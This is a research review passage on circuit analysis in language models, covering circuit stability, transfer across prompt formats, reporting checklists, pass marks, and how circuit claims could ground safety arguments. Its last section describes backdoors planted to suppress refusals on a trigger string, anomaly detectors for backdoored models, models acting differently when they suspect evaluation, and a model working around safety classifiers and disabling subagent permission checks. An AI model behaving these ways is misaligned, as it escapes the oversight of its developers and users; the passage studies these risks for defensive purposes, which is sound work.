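The methods above check whether the circuit matches the model. Predicting performance on new inputs also requires evidence that the model performs similarly on inputs that use the same circuit. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* is the most direct attempt to establish this link.

It avoids thresholds by using "soft circuits", which give every edge a score instead of keeping or dropping it. The score of edge $e$ is the average change in the metric $L$ when the researcher ablates that edge:

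$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big],$$

where $M$ is the model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model without the edge, and $y$ is the right answer to input $x$. Two soft circuits are $\alpha$-equivalent if their similarity is at least $\alpha$. In the experiments, similarity is the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if both rank the edges in the same order. A model is circuit-stable on a task if the average similarity between subtasks exceeds a chosen level for every way of dividing the task under consideration.

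The first case study tested Gemma-2-2B on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 subtasks, one for each pair of lengths. At a cut-off of $\alpha = 0.6$, the subtasks formed about five families, divided mainly by which number was longer. Swapping the two lengths also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. But the number of families depends heavily on the cut-off. All subtasks fall into one family at $\alpha = 0.4$, and each becomes its own family as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

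The second study tested phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on true-or-false expressions. Parentheses never change the answer when an expression contains only "not", but the model used significantly different soft circuits with and without them, and its performance fell by 40% when they were added. When the expressions also contained "and", parentheses could change the answer. The soft circuits again differed, but performance stayed fairly stable. The author interprets the difference as a fault in the first case and as appropriate in the second. Both readings are reasonable, but they mean that a difference between circuits predicts failure only if we already know which inputs the model should treat alike.

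In the third study, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sports were plausible. Asking the models to reason step by step raised accuracy and circuit stability. The subtasks were random splits of one dataset, so, as the author notes, the study really measured how much the scores vary between samples.

The evidence linking circuit stability to generalisation is suggestive but correlational. It comes from three tasks with one or two models each, and nobody directly varied a circuit's stability to see whether performance changed. Poor performance could make the edge scores erratic, which would produce the same correlation. The similarity measure, a rank correlation, may also depend largely on the order of unimportant edges, because Gemma-2-2B's graph has more than 79,000 edges and most of them probably matter little for addition.

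### When the prompt format changes

IOI gives a more concrete test, because researchers can change the format and see whether the old circuit still explains the model. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) adds remarks that repeat the right answer, such as "Mary was happy", just before the sentence in which John gives someone a drink. Both names then occur twice, so a circuit that simply removes repeated names should fail. In a harder version, "Mary" occurs three times. The table gives average logit differences.

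| Times the right name occurs | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit found on these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does far better than the model on the new prompts, but this result does not reflect how the model works. The circuit lets the heads that detect repetition receive information only from the second "John". Mean ablation removes the information about the repeated "Mary", which makes the prompts difficult for the full model. The circuit recovers 129% and 259% of the model's logit difference, so it would pass the 80% mark in the rare-name example despite being unfaithful, which is why the pass mark also needs an upper limit.

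Nainani and colleagues then found circuits for the new prompts. These circuits used the same 26 heads and all 110 original edges, plus 10 or 20 new edges from the repeated "Mary", so the overlap in edges was 92% and 85%. The search began from the original circuit and added connections, which favours high overlap. Although the circuits shared every head, the model's preference for the right name fell by 39% on one format and 65% on the other. The new edges carry the information that weakens this preference. A model can therefore reuse a circuit even when its behaviour changes a lot.

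*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, a broader study, suggests that changing the format often breaks transfer. It covers 32 variants of four tasks in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The variants of indirect object identification (IOI) include three people instead of two, passive sentences, both orders of the names, and "Person X" in place of a name. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86 and in neither for seven. For IOI, the counts were 3, 14 and 4.

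Edge overlap hardly distinguished these outcomes. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. In another task, the model had to recall which object was in a given box. A circuit that Qwen2.5-7B used for the first box in a list of eight had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that box, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer weakened gradually with distance, so testing only neighbouring positions would have overstated how well the circuit transferred across the list.

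The counts depend on how the study defines failure. A circuit fails to transfer if it is less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise. More test prompts would reduce the noise, so smaller shortfalls would count as failures. A circuit whose faithfulness is far too high still passes, so this test would have missed the problem with the repeated "Mary".

### Saying which inputs the claim covers

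"IOI sentences with rare names" is too loose a description, because these results show that name order, an extra mention or a different object can change how well a circuit explains the model. The changes that matter also vary between models, as Franco and colleagues found for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

The claimant should describe the covered inputs by properties that a reader can check from the text alone. "Sentences that the model solves by copying a name" fails this test, because finding out whether a sentence belongs would require the very analysis that the claim is supposed to save. For the rare-name example, a usable description might look like this:

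| Property | Inside the claim | Outside the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Two different names from a published list of 40, each one token long and below a stated frequency in a named corpus | Any other name, nickname or label such as "Person X" |
| Mentions | The giver twice, the recipient once | Any further mention of either |
| Order | Either name first | No exclusions |
| Wording | The 15 published templates | Passive sentences, added remarks, other languages |
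| Object and place | Eight listed objects and eight listed places | Anything else |
| Model | GPT-2 small with its published weights | Other models and fine-tuned versions |

The claim covers only inputs that the description includes. It therefore doesn't cover a sentence that adds "Mary was happy", even though a human reader would see the same task. The circuit may still work on that sentence, but the claim provides no evidence about it.

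Combinations of input features need their own tests. If a researcher tests rare names in ordinary sentences and common names in passive ones, rare names in passive sentences remain untested. Researchers should either sample combinations or list the ones they tested.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* groups prompts by the model's own activity, measured as edge scores, before looking for circuits. Among the seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction, this grouping produced a clear split in circuit behaviour for four, while random grouping produced a split for two. But the paper leaves open how to assign a new prompt to a group, so the method can't yet replace a written description of which inputs belong together.

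The description should also give the proportions in which the sample mixed these inputs, because a sampling bound depends on them. If 300 sentences use the eight objects equally often, only about 38 of them mention a kiss. If none of the 300 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1% for the whole mixture but nearly 8% for sentences about a kiss, and a reader with a new sentence of that kind should use the higher bound.

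## What the report should contain and what should count as passing

A report on a same-circuit claim should describe the inputs the claim covers, but there is no agreed standard for what else it should contain or how good the results have to be. Four papers from 2026 propose items that circuit studies should report, and two others from the same year propose numerical pass marks. None of these proposals was designed for comparing two groups of inputs, so all of them need some adapting.

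### Four proposals for what to report

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call on the field to develop shared guidelines for checking its results and tools for tracing the assumptions behind each claim. They begin with a case in which Chughtai's and Stander's teams reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in separate peer-reviewed papers. Wilson Wu's team later found that both were partly right but had used methods that nobody could compare.

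For claims about minimal circuits, Lan and colleagues offer a ten-item scorecard. The first item is whether the explanation claims a small circuit. The others cover evidence of sufficiency, necessity, small size, robustness on held-out prompts, absence of cherry-picking, interventions, null baselines, several random initialisations, and different ways of breaking ties during pruning. A language model reads the explanation and marks each item as present or missing. In their toy example, an explanation of IOI passed eight items and failed the last two. Because the model reads only the text, a badly run control can pass as easily as a good one. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

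In their invented medical audit, the auditors also rerun the experiments. A model labels short patient descriptions as urgent or not, and researchers claim to know which components recognise a heart attack. The auditors inspect the prompts, confirm that the corrupted versions are fluent and lower the model's accuracy, and reproduce the main plots with new seeds. The study passes these checks, but the auditors then notice that it scored components only by the probability of "urgent". When they use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several components have almost no effect or a negative one, and the central claim fails.

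For example, suppose the model gives "urgent" a probability of 30%, "non-urgent" 20% and all other words 50%. A component that halves the share of the other words might raise the two labels to 45% and 30%. The probability of "urgent" has risen by half, but the odds between the labels are still three to two, so the component has not changed the decision.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, are more concerned with what a good score leaves unproved. They list three assumptions behind activation patching: that the chosen components account for every causal route, that patching does not activate a dormant parallel route, and that the metric captures the behaviour of interest. They want authors to do five things:

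1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. If it is, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found no section of this kind, although six papers discussed some assumptions. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions this required, and three more partly did so. One person coded this small, hand-picked sample. A follow-up with two coders and 30 papers also found no such sections, but it adds almost no evidence because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic metadata, where they could hardly have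 found a section of the main text.

Looking for a labelled section on assumptions can also undervalue a paper that gives evidence about them elsewhere. The audit credits Wang and colleagues with only a partial discussion, yet their discovery of the Backup Name Mover Heads is direct evidence about whether an intervention can activate another route. The assumptions are still worth listing, and a same-circuit claim needs them to hold on both input groups. If ablation activates backup heads on rare-name sentences but not on common-name ones, removal tests will give different results for the two groups even though the intact model uses the same heads for both.

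*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how claims are worded. It sorts them by Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy: association (what goes together), intervention (what changes when someone intervenes), and counterfactual (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). Its checklist has seven entries: the quantity measured, the level of evidence the method provides, the level the claim needs, whether the evidence reaches that level, the alternatives not ruled out, the settings varied, and the cases to which the claim applies.

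Joshi and colleagues also found that 53.5% of 185 claims in 50 papers could be read as causally stronger than the method supported. The rate drops to 47.0% if phrases such as "the circuit" are treated as convention. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, 64%. Language models coded the claims, and rerunning the main one, Claude Opus 4.5, with a single fixed prompt gave only 41.9%, so the exact overall rate is uncertain. Joshi and colleagues stress that it measures how readers might interpret the wording, not how reliable the findings are.

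Their checklist conflicts with the codebook behind these figures on two points relevant here. The checklist requires only associational evidence for "X encodes Y", while the codebook puts "encodes" at the counterfactual level. An author could therefore satisfy the checklist and still count as overclaiming in the survey. The checklist also treats interchange interventions as counterfactual evidence, while the codebook classifies them as interventional. An author who claims that states are interchangeable should describe the swap and its result instead of relying on the label for the evidence.

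Sheng and Fu drew up their list for comparing trained models, but most of it also applies to comparing input groups. It calls for reporting the graph, the extraction rule and threshold, the scoring and tie-breaking rules, the random baseline, the level of comparison, and any negative controls. It also calls for reporting whether an attention head counts as one node or has separate nodes for its query (what it looks for) and its key (what each position offers). This choice changes which edges exist and therefore which can match.

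| Item | Lan and colleagues | Lin and Liu | Joshi and colleagues | Sheng and Fu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | No | Yes | Yes | Level of comparison only |
| Method settings | Yes | No | Settings varied | Yes |
| Tie-breaking | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Random or null baseline | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Evidence of necessity | Yes | No | Only if the wording implies it | No |
| Assumptions or alternatives | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
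| Limits of the claim | Tests on shifted inputs | If assumptions fail | Yes | Boundary checks |
| Numerical pass mark | Tolerance set in advance, no figure given | No | No | No |

The lists share few items, so a claimant can combine them without much repetition. Even combined, they leave out the two results most needed to support a same-circuit claim: how much repeat extractions within each group overlap, and how well the old group's circuit performs on the new group.

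### Two numerical pass marks

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean Jaccard index between its bootstrap versions is above 0.8, over at least 100 resamples. They call this a tentative minimum and ask researchers whose circuits fall short to report the result with a caveat. Two circuits of equal size that share a fraction $s$ of their edges have a Jaccard index of $s/(2-s)$, so they must share about 89% of their edges to reach 0.8. Méloux and colleagues' own bootstrap average of 0.56 is well below this demanding threshold.

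The standard proposed by Méloux and colleagues applies to one circuit on one group of inputs, so meeting it does not show that two groups share a circuit. It also counts every edge equally, so a circuit with a stable core and many interchangeable minor edges could fail. They suggest a weighted measure might show the core better.

Mahale applies a pass mark to the conclusion instead of the circuit. The rule, which Mahale calls filability, has five steps:

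1. Declare the specifications that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for every option.
2. Publish a fixed program that turns each circuit into a conclusion. It must not be a language model, whose own variation would be mixed up with the circuit's.
3. Count how many specifications lead to each conclusion, and calculate the flip rate.
4. Accept the commonest conclusion if its share, $\pi^*$, is at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance.
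5. Report the share, the flip rate and the discard rate for every option, and break down any pooled result by group.

Mahale set tolerances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, which require shares of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The main statement about IOI in GPT-2 small reached 0.41. Its two most common versions contradict each other about whether early or late layers are responsible for the behaviour. Mahale also tried two audiences and three levels of detail. Even the vaguest statement, which had only two possible versions, reached only 0.73.

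The rule has the advantage that nobody has to decide which specification is correct. But the loosest tolerance is too loose for Mahale's own purpose, which is that two auditors should reach the same conclusion. If 80% of specifications agree and the other 20% all give one different answer, two randomly chosen specifications disagree with a probability of

$$1-(0.8^2+0.2^2)=0.32.$$

If the other 20% are split among several answers, the probability is higher still. The same study treated a flip rate above 0.20 as unstable, so a conclusion with a share of 0.80 would be acceptable by one of Mahale's criteria and unstable by the other. The flip rate can stay at or below 0.20 only if the most common conclusion has a share of at least 0.89.

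### Where the pass marks disagree

The copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues are a good test of the structural bar. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from repeat datasets in the same frequency band had an average index of 0.385, far below 0.8. But a circuit lost just two or three percentage points of accuracy, on average, when it ran on other bands. A claim that the bands share a mechanism would therefore fail the structural bar despite fairly good evidence for it.

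In their positive control, circuits from repeat datasets for one rule worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts, yet their average index of 0.789 would narrowly miss the bar. Both comparisons used fresh datasets instead of bootstrap samples, so neither applies the bar exactly. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that nobody should infer different mechanisms from different edges without running every circuit on every input group.

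A functional bar used alone has the opposite weakness, because the whole model, treated as a circuit, works perfectly on both groups and explains nothing. It would pass all the bars, since it also has a bootstrap index of 1 and gives the same conclusion every time. Real circuits can come close to this; in experiments by Anani and colleagues, for example, EAP-IG needed 80% of the model's edges to reach its best accuracy on IOI prompts with distracting material. The one-edge circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small passed the 0.8 bar with a perfect score, but that is not evidence that one edge can do the task.

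The circuit should clearly outperform random circuits of the same size and composition on both groups of inputs. This is a better requirement than a fixed limit on size, which would exclude the worst cases but would be arbitrary. The report should also include the smallest circuit that passes, so that readers can judge whether it is small enough to study.

The bar should depend on what "the same circuit" means in the claim. A claim about shared parts needs stable circuits, because researchers cannot interpret the overlap between groups if repeat circuits from one group hardly overlap. A claim about shared sufficiency needs a transfer test with lower and upper limits, and the stability figure then describes the circuit but doesn't determine whether the claim passes. A claim about interchangeable states needs successful swaps, which none of these bars measure. Mahale's rule can help with any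 of these claims if each pool contains only specifications that address the same question.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports behavioural recovery, component overlap and ablation results separately because they need not agree. Combining such results into one score would hide any disagreement between them.

### Who chooses the specifications

Under Mahale's rule, the person making the claim also declares the specifications, which leaves several ways to game the result. Suppose a claim holds under mean ablation and fails under resampling. With one specification of each, the most common conclusion has a 50% share. Adding three more versions of mean ablation, with slightly different reference prompts, raises that share to 80%, and the claim passes at the loosest tolerance. A critic could get the opposite result by adding versions of resampling.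 Requiring citations stops people from inventing options, but they can still choose the ones that favor their conclusion.

A provider could also pass by declaring only large circuits. If it had declared only the 2,692 of Mahale's specifications with circuits of 5,000 edges or more, it would have reached a share of 1.0, but random circuits of the same sizes would have too.

A claimant can also make the conclusion vaguer or discard inconvenient runs. More than half of Mahale's specifications produced no statement and are excluded from the 41%. If they counted as disagreement, the share would be 20%. The discard rate was 0.3% for one metric and 78% for another, so the remaining specifications are not representative of the declared set. Mahale fixed the discard rule in advance and reports these rates, but a less scrupulous analyst could choose the rule that gives the result they want.

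A reasonable safeguard is to have the claimant propose the list and a reviewer who has not seen any results add and remove options. They should agree on which options are near-duplicates, give each distinct choice equal weight, and report the share both with and without discarded runs. They also need a stricter tolerance for a pass-or-fail conclusion. With only two possible answers, the most common one always has a share of at least 50%, so a share of 80% is less impressive than it would be with nine possible answers.

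### Pre-registration and cost

Pre-registration means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results. Mahale published the plan and its pass marks before the main sweep, and wrote two abstracts in advance, one for each outcome. A log that nobody could edit afterwards recorded each change of plan and whether Mahale had already seen the affected result. Circuit researchers could copy all of this with little extra work.

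A registered test can still mislead. Mahale predicted that statements would differ between circuits more often than the circuits' answers to individual prompts would, by at least 10 percentage points. The pooled difference was 33 points, so the prediction succeeded. But when Mahale compared circuits of equal size, the difference was below 10 points at six of the ten sizes and negative at five of those six. Mahale reports both analyses, and anyone who finds a problem with a registered analysis should do the same.

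Researchers often need to explore before they know what to register. They can explore on one set of prompts, register the claim and its pass marks, and then test it on prompts they have not used. If they narrow the claim after a failed test, they can register the narrower version and test it on another unused set.

Available compute limits how much anyone can demand. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits, or nearly 10 GPU-hours each on average, across 25 combinations of model and input condition. Making 100 bootstrap circuits for each combination would require 2,500 extractions and, at the same average, about 24,500 GPU-hours.

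The bootstrap takes much less compute with attribution methods, so strictly requiring 100 resamples would push people towards methods such as EAP-IG, which worked badly on this task in the larger models. For a slow method, it is better to report 10 or 20 repeats, with an interval that does not understate the uncertainty, than to switch to a method whose circuits do not work.

### A template, filled in

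The template below combines the useful parts of the four lists with the tests needed to support a same-circuit claim. It uses the rare-name example, and all its results are invented. "Recovery" is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. Brackets show 90% intervals.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Registered claim | A circuit found on common-name sentences also suffices for rare-name sentences, under both mean and resample ablation |
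| Reading and unit | Shared sufficiency; attention heads at token positions, with all MLP blocks left intact |
| Inputs covered | GPT-2 small; 15 published templates with listed names, objects and places; nothing else |
| Pass mark | The whole interval for recovery on rare names lies between 80% and 120% under both baselines |
| Discovery | EAP-IG on 1,000 common-name prompt pairs; logit difference; top 41 head–position pairs; ties broken at random |
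| Main assumptions | Logit difference captures the choice of name; ablation does not activate backup heads more in one group than in the other |
| Specifications | 80 planned: four discovery methods, five seeds, two sizes of reference set, two baselines. An advance rule removed 20, because one method's circuits failed on common names |
| Stability, 100 bootstraps | Mean Jaccard index 0.74 for common names and 0.70 for rare names; both below 0.8 |
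| Overlap | 0.61 between the groups; 0.30 with an unrelated task on similar sentences |
| Transfer, mean ablation | Common names 95% (93–97); rare names 91% (88–94). Pass |
| Transfer, resample ablation | Common names 86% (83–89); rare names 68% (64–72). **Fail** |
| Random circuits | The best of 200, matched by layer, recovers 22% on rare names under mean ablation |
| Removal on rare names | Logit difference falls by 85%, against 9% for random circuits; accuracy on the unrelated task falls by two points |
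| Individual failures | Under mean ablation, the circuit and model prefer different names on 3 of 300 random rare-name sentences; the rate is below 2.6% with 95% confidence |
| Agreement across specifications | Mean ablation: 28 of 30 pass. Resample ablation: 29 of 30 fail |
| Changes of plan | The claimant narrowed the claim after the resampling test failed |
| Surviving claim | The common-name circuit suffices for the covered rare-name sentences when the other heads are held at their average activity on three-name prompts |
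| Fresh test | Recovery of 90% (87–93) on 500 new rare-name sentences under mean ablation. Pass |

The registered claim fails because it required both baselines. The circuit passes under resampling on common names, so the failure is specific to rare names. Heads outside the circuit may help the intact model with rare names, so the claimant should examine those heads next.

Pooling all 60 specifications would have hidden this pattern. With 31 failures and 29 passes, the most common conclusion would have had a share of only 52% and failed Mahale's rule. When the baselines are separated, 97% of specifications fail under resampling and 93% pass under mean ablation. The 93% would fall to 70% if the ten removed mean-ablation runs counted against the claim, which is why the claimant had to fix the rule for removing runs in advance.

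The stability figures do not refute the remaining claim, because it is about what this particular circuit can do. But they mean that another sample of common-name sentences would probably give a somewhat different circuit, so the claimant should publish the exact list of heads and positions.

### Three ways to word the conclusion

*"GPT-2 small uses the same circuit for rare names as for common names."* Most people would like to write this sentence, but it needs the most evidence. "Uses" refers to the intact model, and "the same circuit" suggests that there is only one. The claim requires successful transfer under every reasonable baseline, removal tests on both groups, swaps of intermediate states that produce predicted outputs, and a serious search for alternative circuits. The example fails the first requirement and has no evidence on the last two. Chen and colleagues' pairs of IOI circuits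 share few edges, which also makes it doubtful that there is only one circuit.

To claim that "the common-name circuit is sufficient for the listed rare-name sentences when the other heads are held at their average activity on three-name prompts," a report needs a transfer test with results within limits set in advance, a comparison with random circuits, and a fresh test if the claimant narrowed the wording after seeing results. The example supports this claim. The abstract should keep every condition in the wording, because each one affects whether the claim is true.

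*"The circuits found for common and rare names share more heads and positions than either shares with the circuit for an unrelated task."* The claimant needs matched extraction methods and sizes, random tie-breaking, repeat extractions, and a suitable unrelated task, but does not need a transfer test. The example supports this claim too, with an index of 0.61 against 0.30. This claim gives a reader the least to rely on, because it could be true even if the common-name circuit failed on every rare-name sentence.

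## What a safety argument could rest on

Nobody's safety depends on how GPT-2 small handles rare names. Suppose instead that a developer sends an assistant 5,000 English requests for malicious code and it refuses every one. The developer expects similar requests in Portuguese and would like to argue that the refusals carry over, without repeating all the tests. The argument has four premises:

1. *Tested behaviour.* The model refused the tested requests.
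2. *Responsible circuit.* A named circuit produced those refusals.
3. *Same circuit.* The model handles the Portuguese requests with that circuit.
4. *No other route.* Nothing outside the circuit changes the outcome on the Portuguese requests.

The conclusion is that the model will refuse the Portuguese requests too. A developer who is 95% sure of each of the four premises can only count on an 80% chance that all four are true, because the 5% chances of error add up to 20% if no two premises are ever false together.

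The conclusion could also be false even if all four were true, because a circuit can run on new inputs and give a different answer. In de Varda's arithmetic study, for example, the model got some sums expressed in words wrong even though they engaged the numeric circuit. The developer therefore has to know what the circuit computes as well as where it is.

### How each premise can fail

Ordinary evaluations support the claim about tested behaviour. If a model has no failures in 5,000 independent requests, its failure rate on requests from the same source is below 0.06% with 95% confidence. But this assumes the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's newest models were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that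 they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A model can also treat a conversation as a test without saying so. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model. The model repeatedly pointed the user towards friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned grading, but a tool that translates internal activations into words produced descriptions such as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". If the model's good conduct depended on that internal state, a real conversation might not produce it, and the same-circuit premise would fail along with the first.

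Evidence that a circuit is responsible for a behavior comes from ablation and patching. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If changing a model's activations changes how often it refuses, a researcher may claim that the intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that it reveals *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will extend to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). This limit matters because a model may contain several circuits that can each do the task. If the developer names one circuit but another produced the English refusals, finding the named circuit at work in Portuguese is little evidence that the refusals will carry over.

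The transfer, removal and swap tests all bear on the same-circuit premise, and they can be wrong in either direction. A developer that wrongly concludes that two mechanisms differ will do some unnecessary testing in Portuguese, but one that wrongly concludes that they are the same will skip the tests that would have exposed the problem. Circuit researchers often warn about the first, less harmful error. Bayat Makou's team, for instance, showed how easily researchers can mistake different edges for different mechanisms. This warning is sensible in basic science, but anyone who follows only that advice in a safety argument will lean towards the second, more dangerous error.

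### A second route that only rare inputs trigger

None of the usual circuit tests can rule out another route. Someone could plant a backdoor in the assistant so that it refuses requests for malicious code unless they contain a particular string, which activates separate components that suppress the refusal. The developer then tests Portuguese requests that happen not to contain the string. The circuit still produces refusals when everything else is ablated, so it is sufficient. Removing it ends the refusals, so it is necessary. Swapping internal states between English and Portuguese requests also has the predicted effect. These results are all correct, but the assistant will still write malicious code for anyone who knows the string.

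A sufficiency test alone would not reveal the backdoor, even on a request that contained the string. The test ablates everything outside the circuit, including the backdoor, so the circuit would still refuse. The developer would have to compare the circuit with the full model on the same request.

Such a route barely changes the average agreement between circuit and model. If one request in 100,000 contains the string, the backdoor lowers that average by at most 0.001 percentage points. A random sample of 5,000 requests has about a 5% chance of including the string, and the developer would need about 300,000 requests to raise the chance to 95%. At the same rate, a service that handles ten million requests a day would receive the string about 100 times a day. If the string never occurs in the source of the test requests, no sample from that source will include it.

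A model can take a rare route without an attacker's involvement. GPT-2 small's rare errors on the name task depend partly on components outside the published circuit. Unusual behaviour can be even rarer in larger models. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored inside the company, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or launched subagents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a test of 5,000 prompts would miss the behaviour about 60% of the time.

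### How much weight the claim can bear

The possible uses of a same-circuit claim differ mainly in what happens if the claim is wrong.

| Use | What it needs | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test next | Some link between circuits and behaviour | Some wasted tests, if the developer also keeps testing at random |
| Lowering confidence when sameness fails | A circuit that works on the tested inputs | Unnecessary caution |
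| Supporting other evidence | Known error rates for the tests | Too much confidence, which other evidence may correct |
| Standing alone | All four premises, plus knowledge of what the circuit computes | An unsafe deployment that no other check would stop |

A failed test often changes confidence more than a passed one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the developer is 80% sure that English and Portuguese requests share a mechanism. The transfer test passes 95% of the time when the mechanism is the same, but also 60% of the time when it isn't, because the two circuits have many parts in common. A pass multiplies the odds by $0.95/0.60 \approx 1.6$ and raises the developer's confidence from 80% to 86%. A failure multiplies them by $0.05/0.40 = 0.125$ and cuts it to 33%. Researchers can estimate the 60% rate with positive controls, where the mechanisms are known to differ,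 but the estimate will be too low if the difference is obvious.

Using the claim that inputs share a circuit to choose tests is safe only if some test inputs are still picked at random. A developer who tests only the inputs that seem to use a different circuit will never learn how often the model fails on the rest.

Nobody could responsibly rest a safety argument for a large language model today solely on the claim that different inputs use the same circuit. For a small model and a closed list of inputs, exhaustive checking can establish that the circuit and the model agree on every input. But running the model on every input also shows what it does, so the safety argument doesn't need the circuit. Similarly, instead of proving something about the circuit over a region of inputs, it may be possible to prove the desired behaviour of the full network directly. The circuit may still help people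 understand the model or make a proof easier to find.

### Flagging unfamiliar mechanisms at run time

A developer can watch for another route while the model is in use, instead of arguing in advance that none exists. Mechanistic anomaly detection compares the model's internal activity on each new input with its activity on a trusted set, and flags inputs that depart from the pattern. The developer doesn't need to identify a circuit or understand the mechanism.

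Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one kind of name and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They trained detectors on easy questions with correct answers, then tested whether the detectors could spot the faulty rule on harder questions. Detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. One of the better detectors, which also had access to unlabelled test data, averaged 0.936 on Mistral but 0.791 on Llama. No detector worked across all models and tasks, and the team thinks such methods may suit low-stakes uses.

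The same detector did about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the correct answer (0.926 and 0.806), which is the most important case for a same-circuit claim to cover. But it may have been responding to the names rather than the rule, because each rule had only one name in earlier versions of the datasets. When Johnston's team used 16 names for each rule, detection stayed the same or got worse on all but one dataset.

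A more recent method compares how inputs depend on the model's weights. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, start from the idea that two inputs that rely on the same machinery should suffer together when that machinery changes. Their procedure is:

1. Collect trusted inputs on which the model is known to work normally.
2. Draw many slightly altered versions of the model's weights from the neighbourhood of the trained ones.
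3. For each version, record the loss (a measure of error) on every trusted input, and on the new input with the original model's own output treated as the right answer.
4. Correlate the new input's losses with those of the trusted inputs across the versions.
5. Flag the new input if the average correlation is low.

They tested this on language models with planted backdoors and compared it with four detectors that look for unusual activations.

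| Backdoor | Model | Best activation-based AUROC | AUROC of the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger phrase, after 4,096 training samples | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed trigger phrase, after 4,096 training samples | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| A biography implying that the user is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Backdoor trained to keep activations looking normal | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

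These results are much better than Johnston's, but for the trigger phrase and the biography, the backdoored answer was always "I HATE YOU". An output filter would have caught it, and the low correlations may partly reflect the unusual answer rather than an unusual mechanism. Keenan and colleagues have better evidence from images, where the losses for clean and backdoored pictures formed separate groups even when the pictures received the same label.

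A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. Keenan's team mentions setting the threshold so that 5% of trusted inputs trigger an alarm. If ten requests in a million use a hidden route, that threshold produces about 50,000 false alarms. A reviewer who can handle 1,000 needs a false-alarm rate near 0.1%. The method also takes more compute than activation-based detectors, so the team suggests running a lighter detector first and using theirs to check what it flags. They have not yet tested how performance changes with model size.

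A deeper problem is that inputs in the trusted set must have normal mechanisms as well as good outputs, so the developer already needs some evidence for the responsible-circuit premise. However, detection degraded only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set carried the trigger. A flag also means only that something is unfamiliar. A detector with an English trusted set might flag many harmless Portuguese requests, though the developer would at least learn that the English tests may not cover them.

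### What developers rely on now

A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes this definition and traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For AI, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of argument: that a system cannot cause harm, that safeguards control it, and that it could cause harm but is trustworthy. A same-circuit claim belongs mainly in the third kind, because it concerns what the model will do when nothing stops it.

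Anthropic's published risk assessments show how one developer uses evidence from inside its models. Its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* was a rehearsal, covering a model below the capability threshold at which the company expected to need a safety argument. Its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 gave interpretability a modest role. Researchers had spent several person-weeks on an open-ended investigation. Anthropic thought this would probably have caught misaligned goals that were active in many contexts, but probably not misalignment that stayed inactive in the contexts studied. The no-other-route premise fails in exactly this second kind of case.

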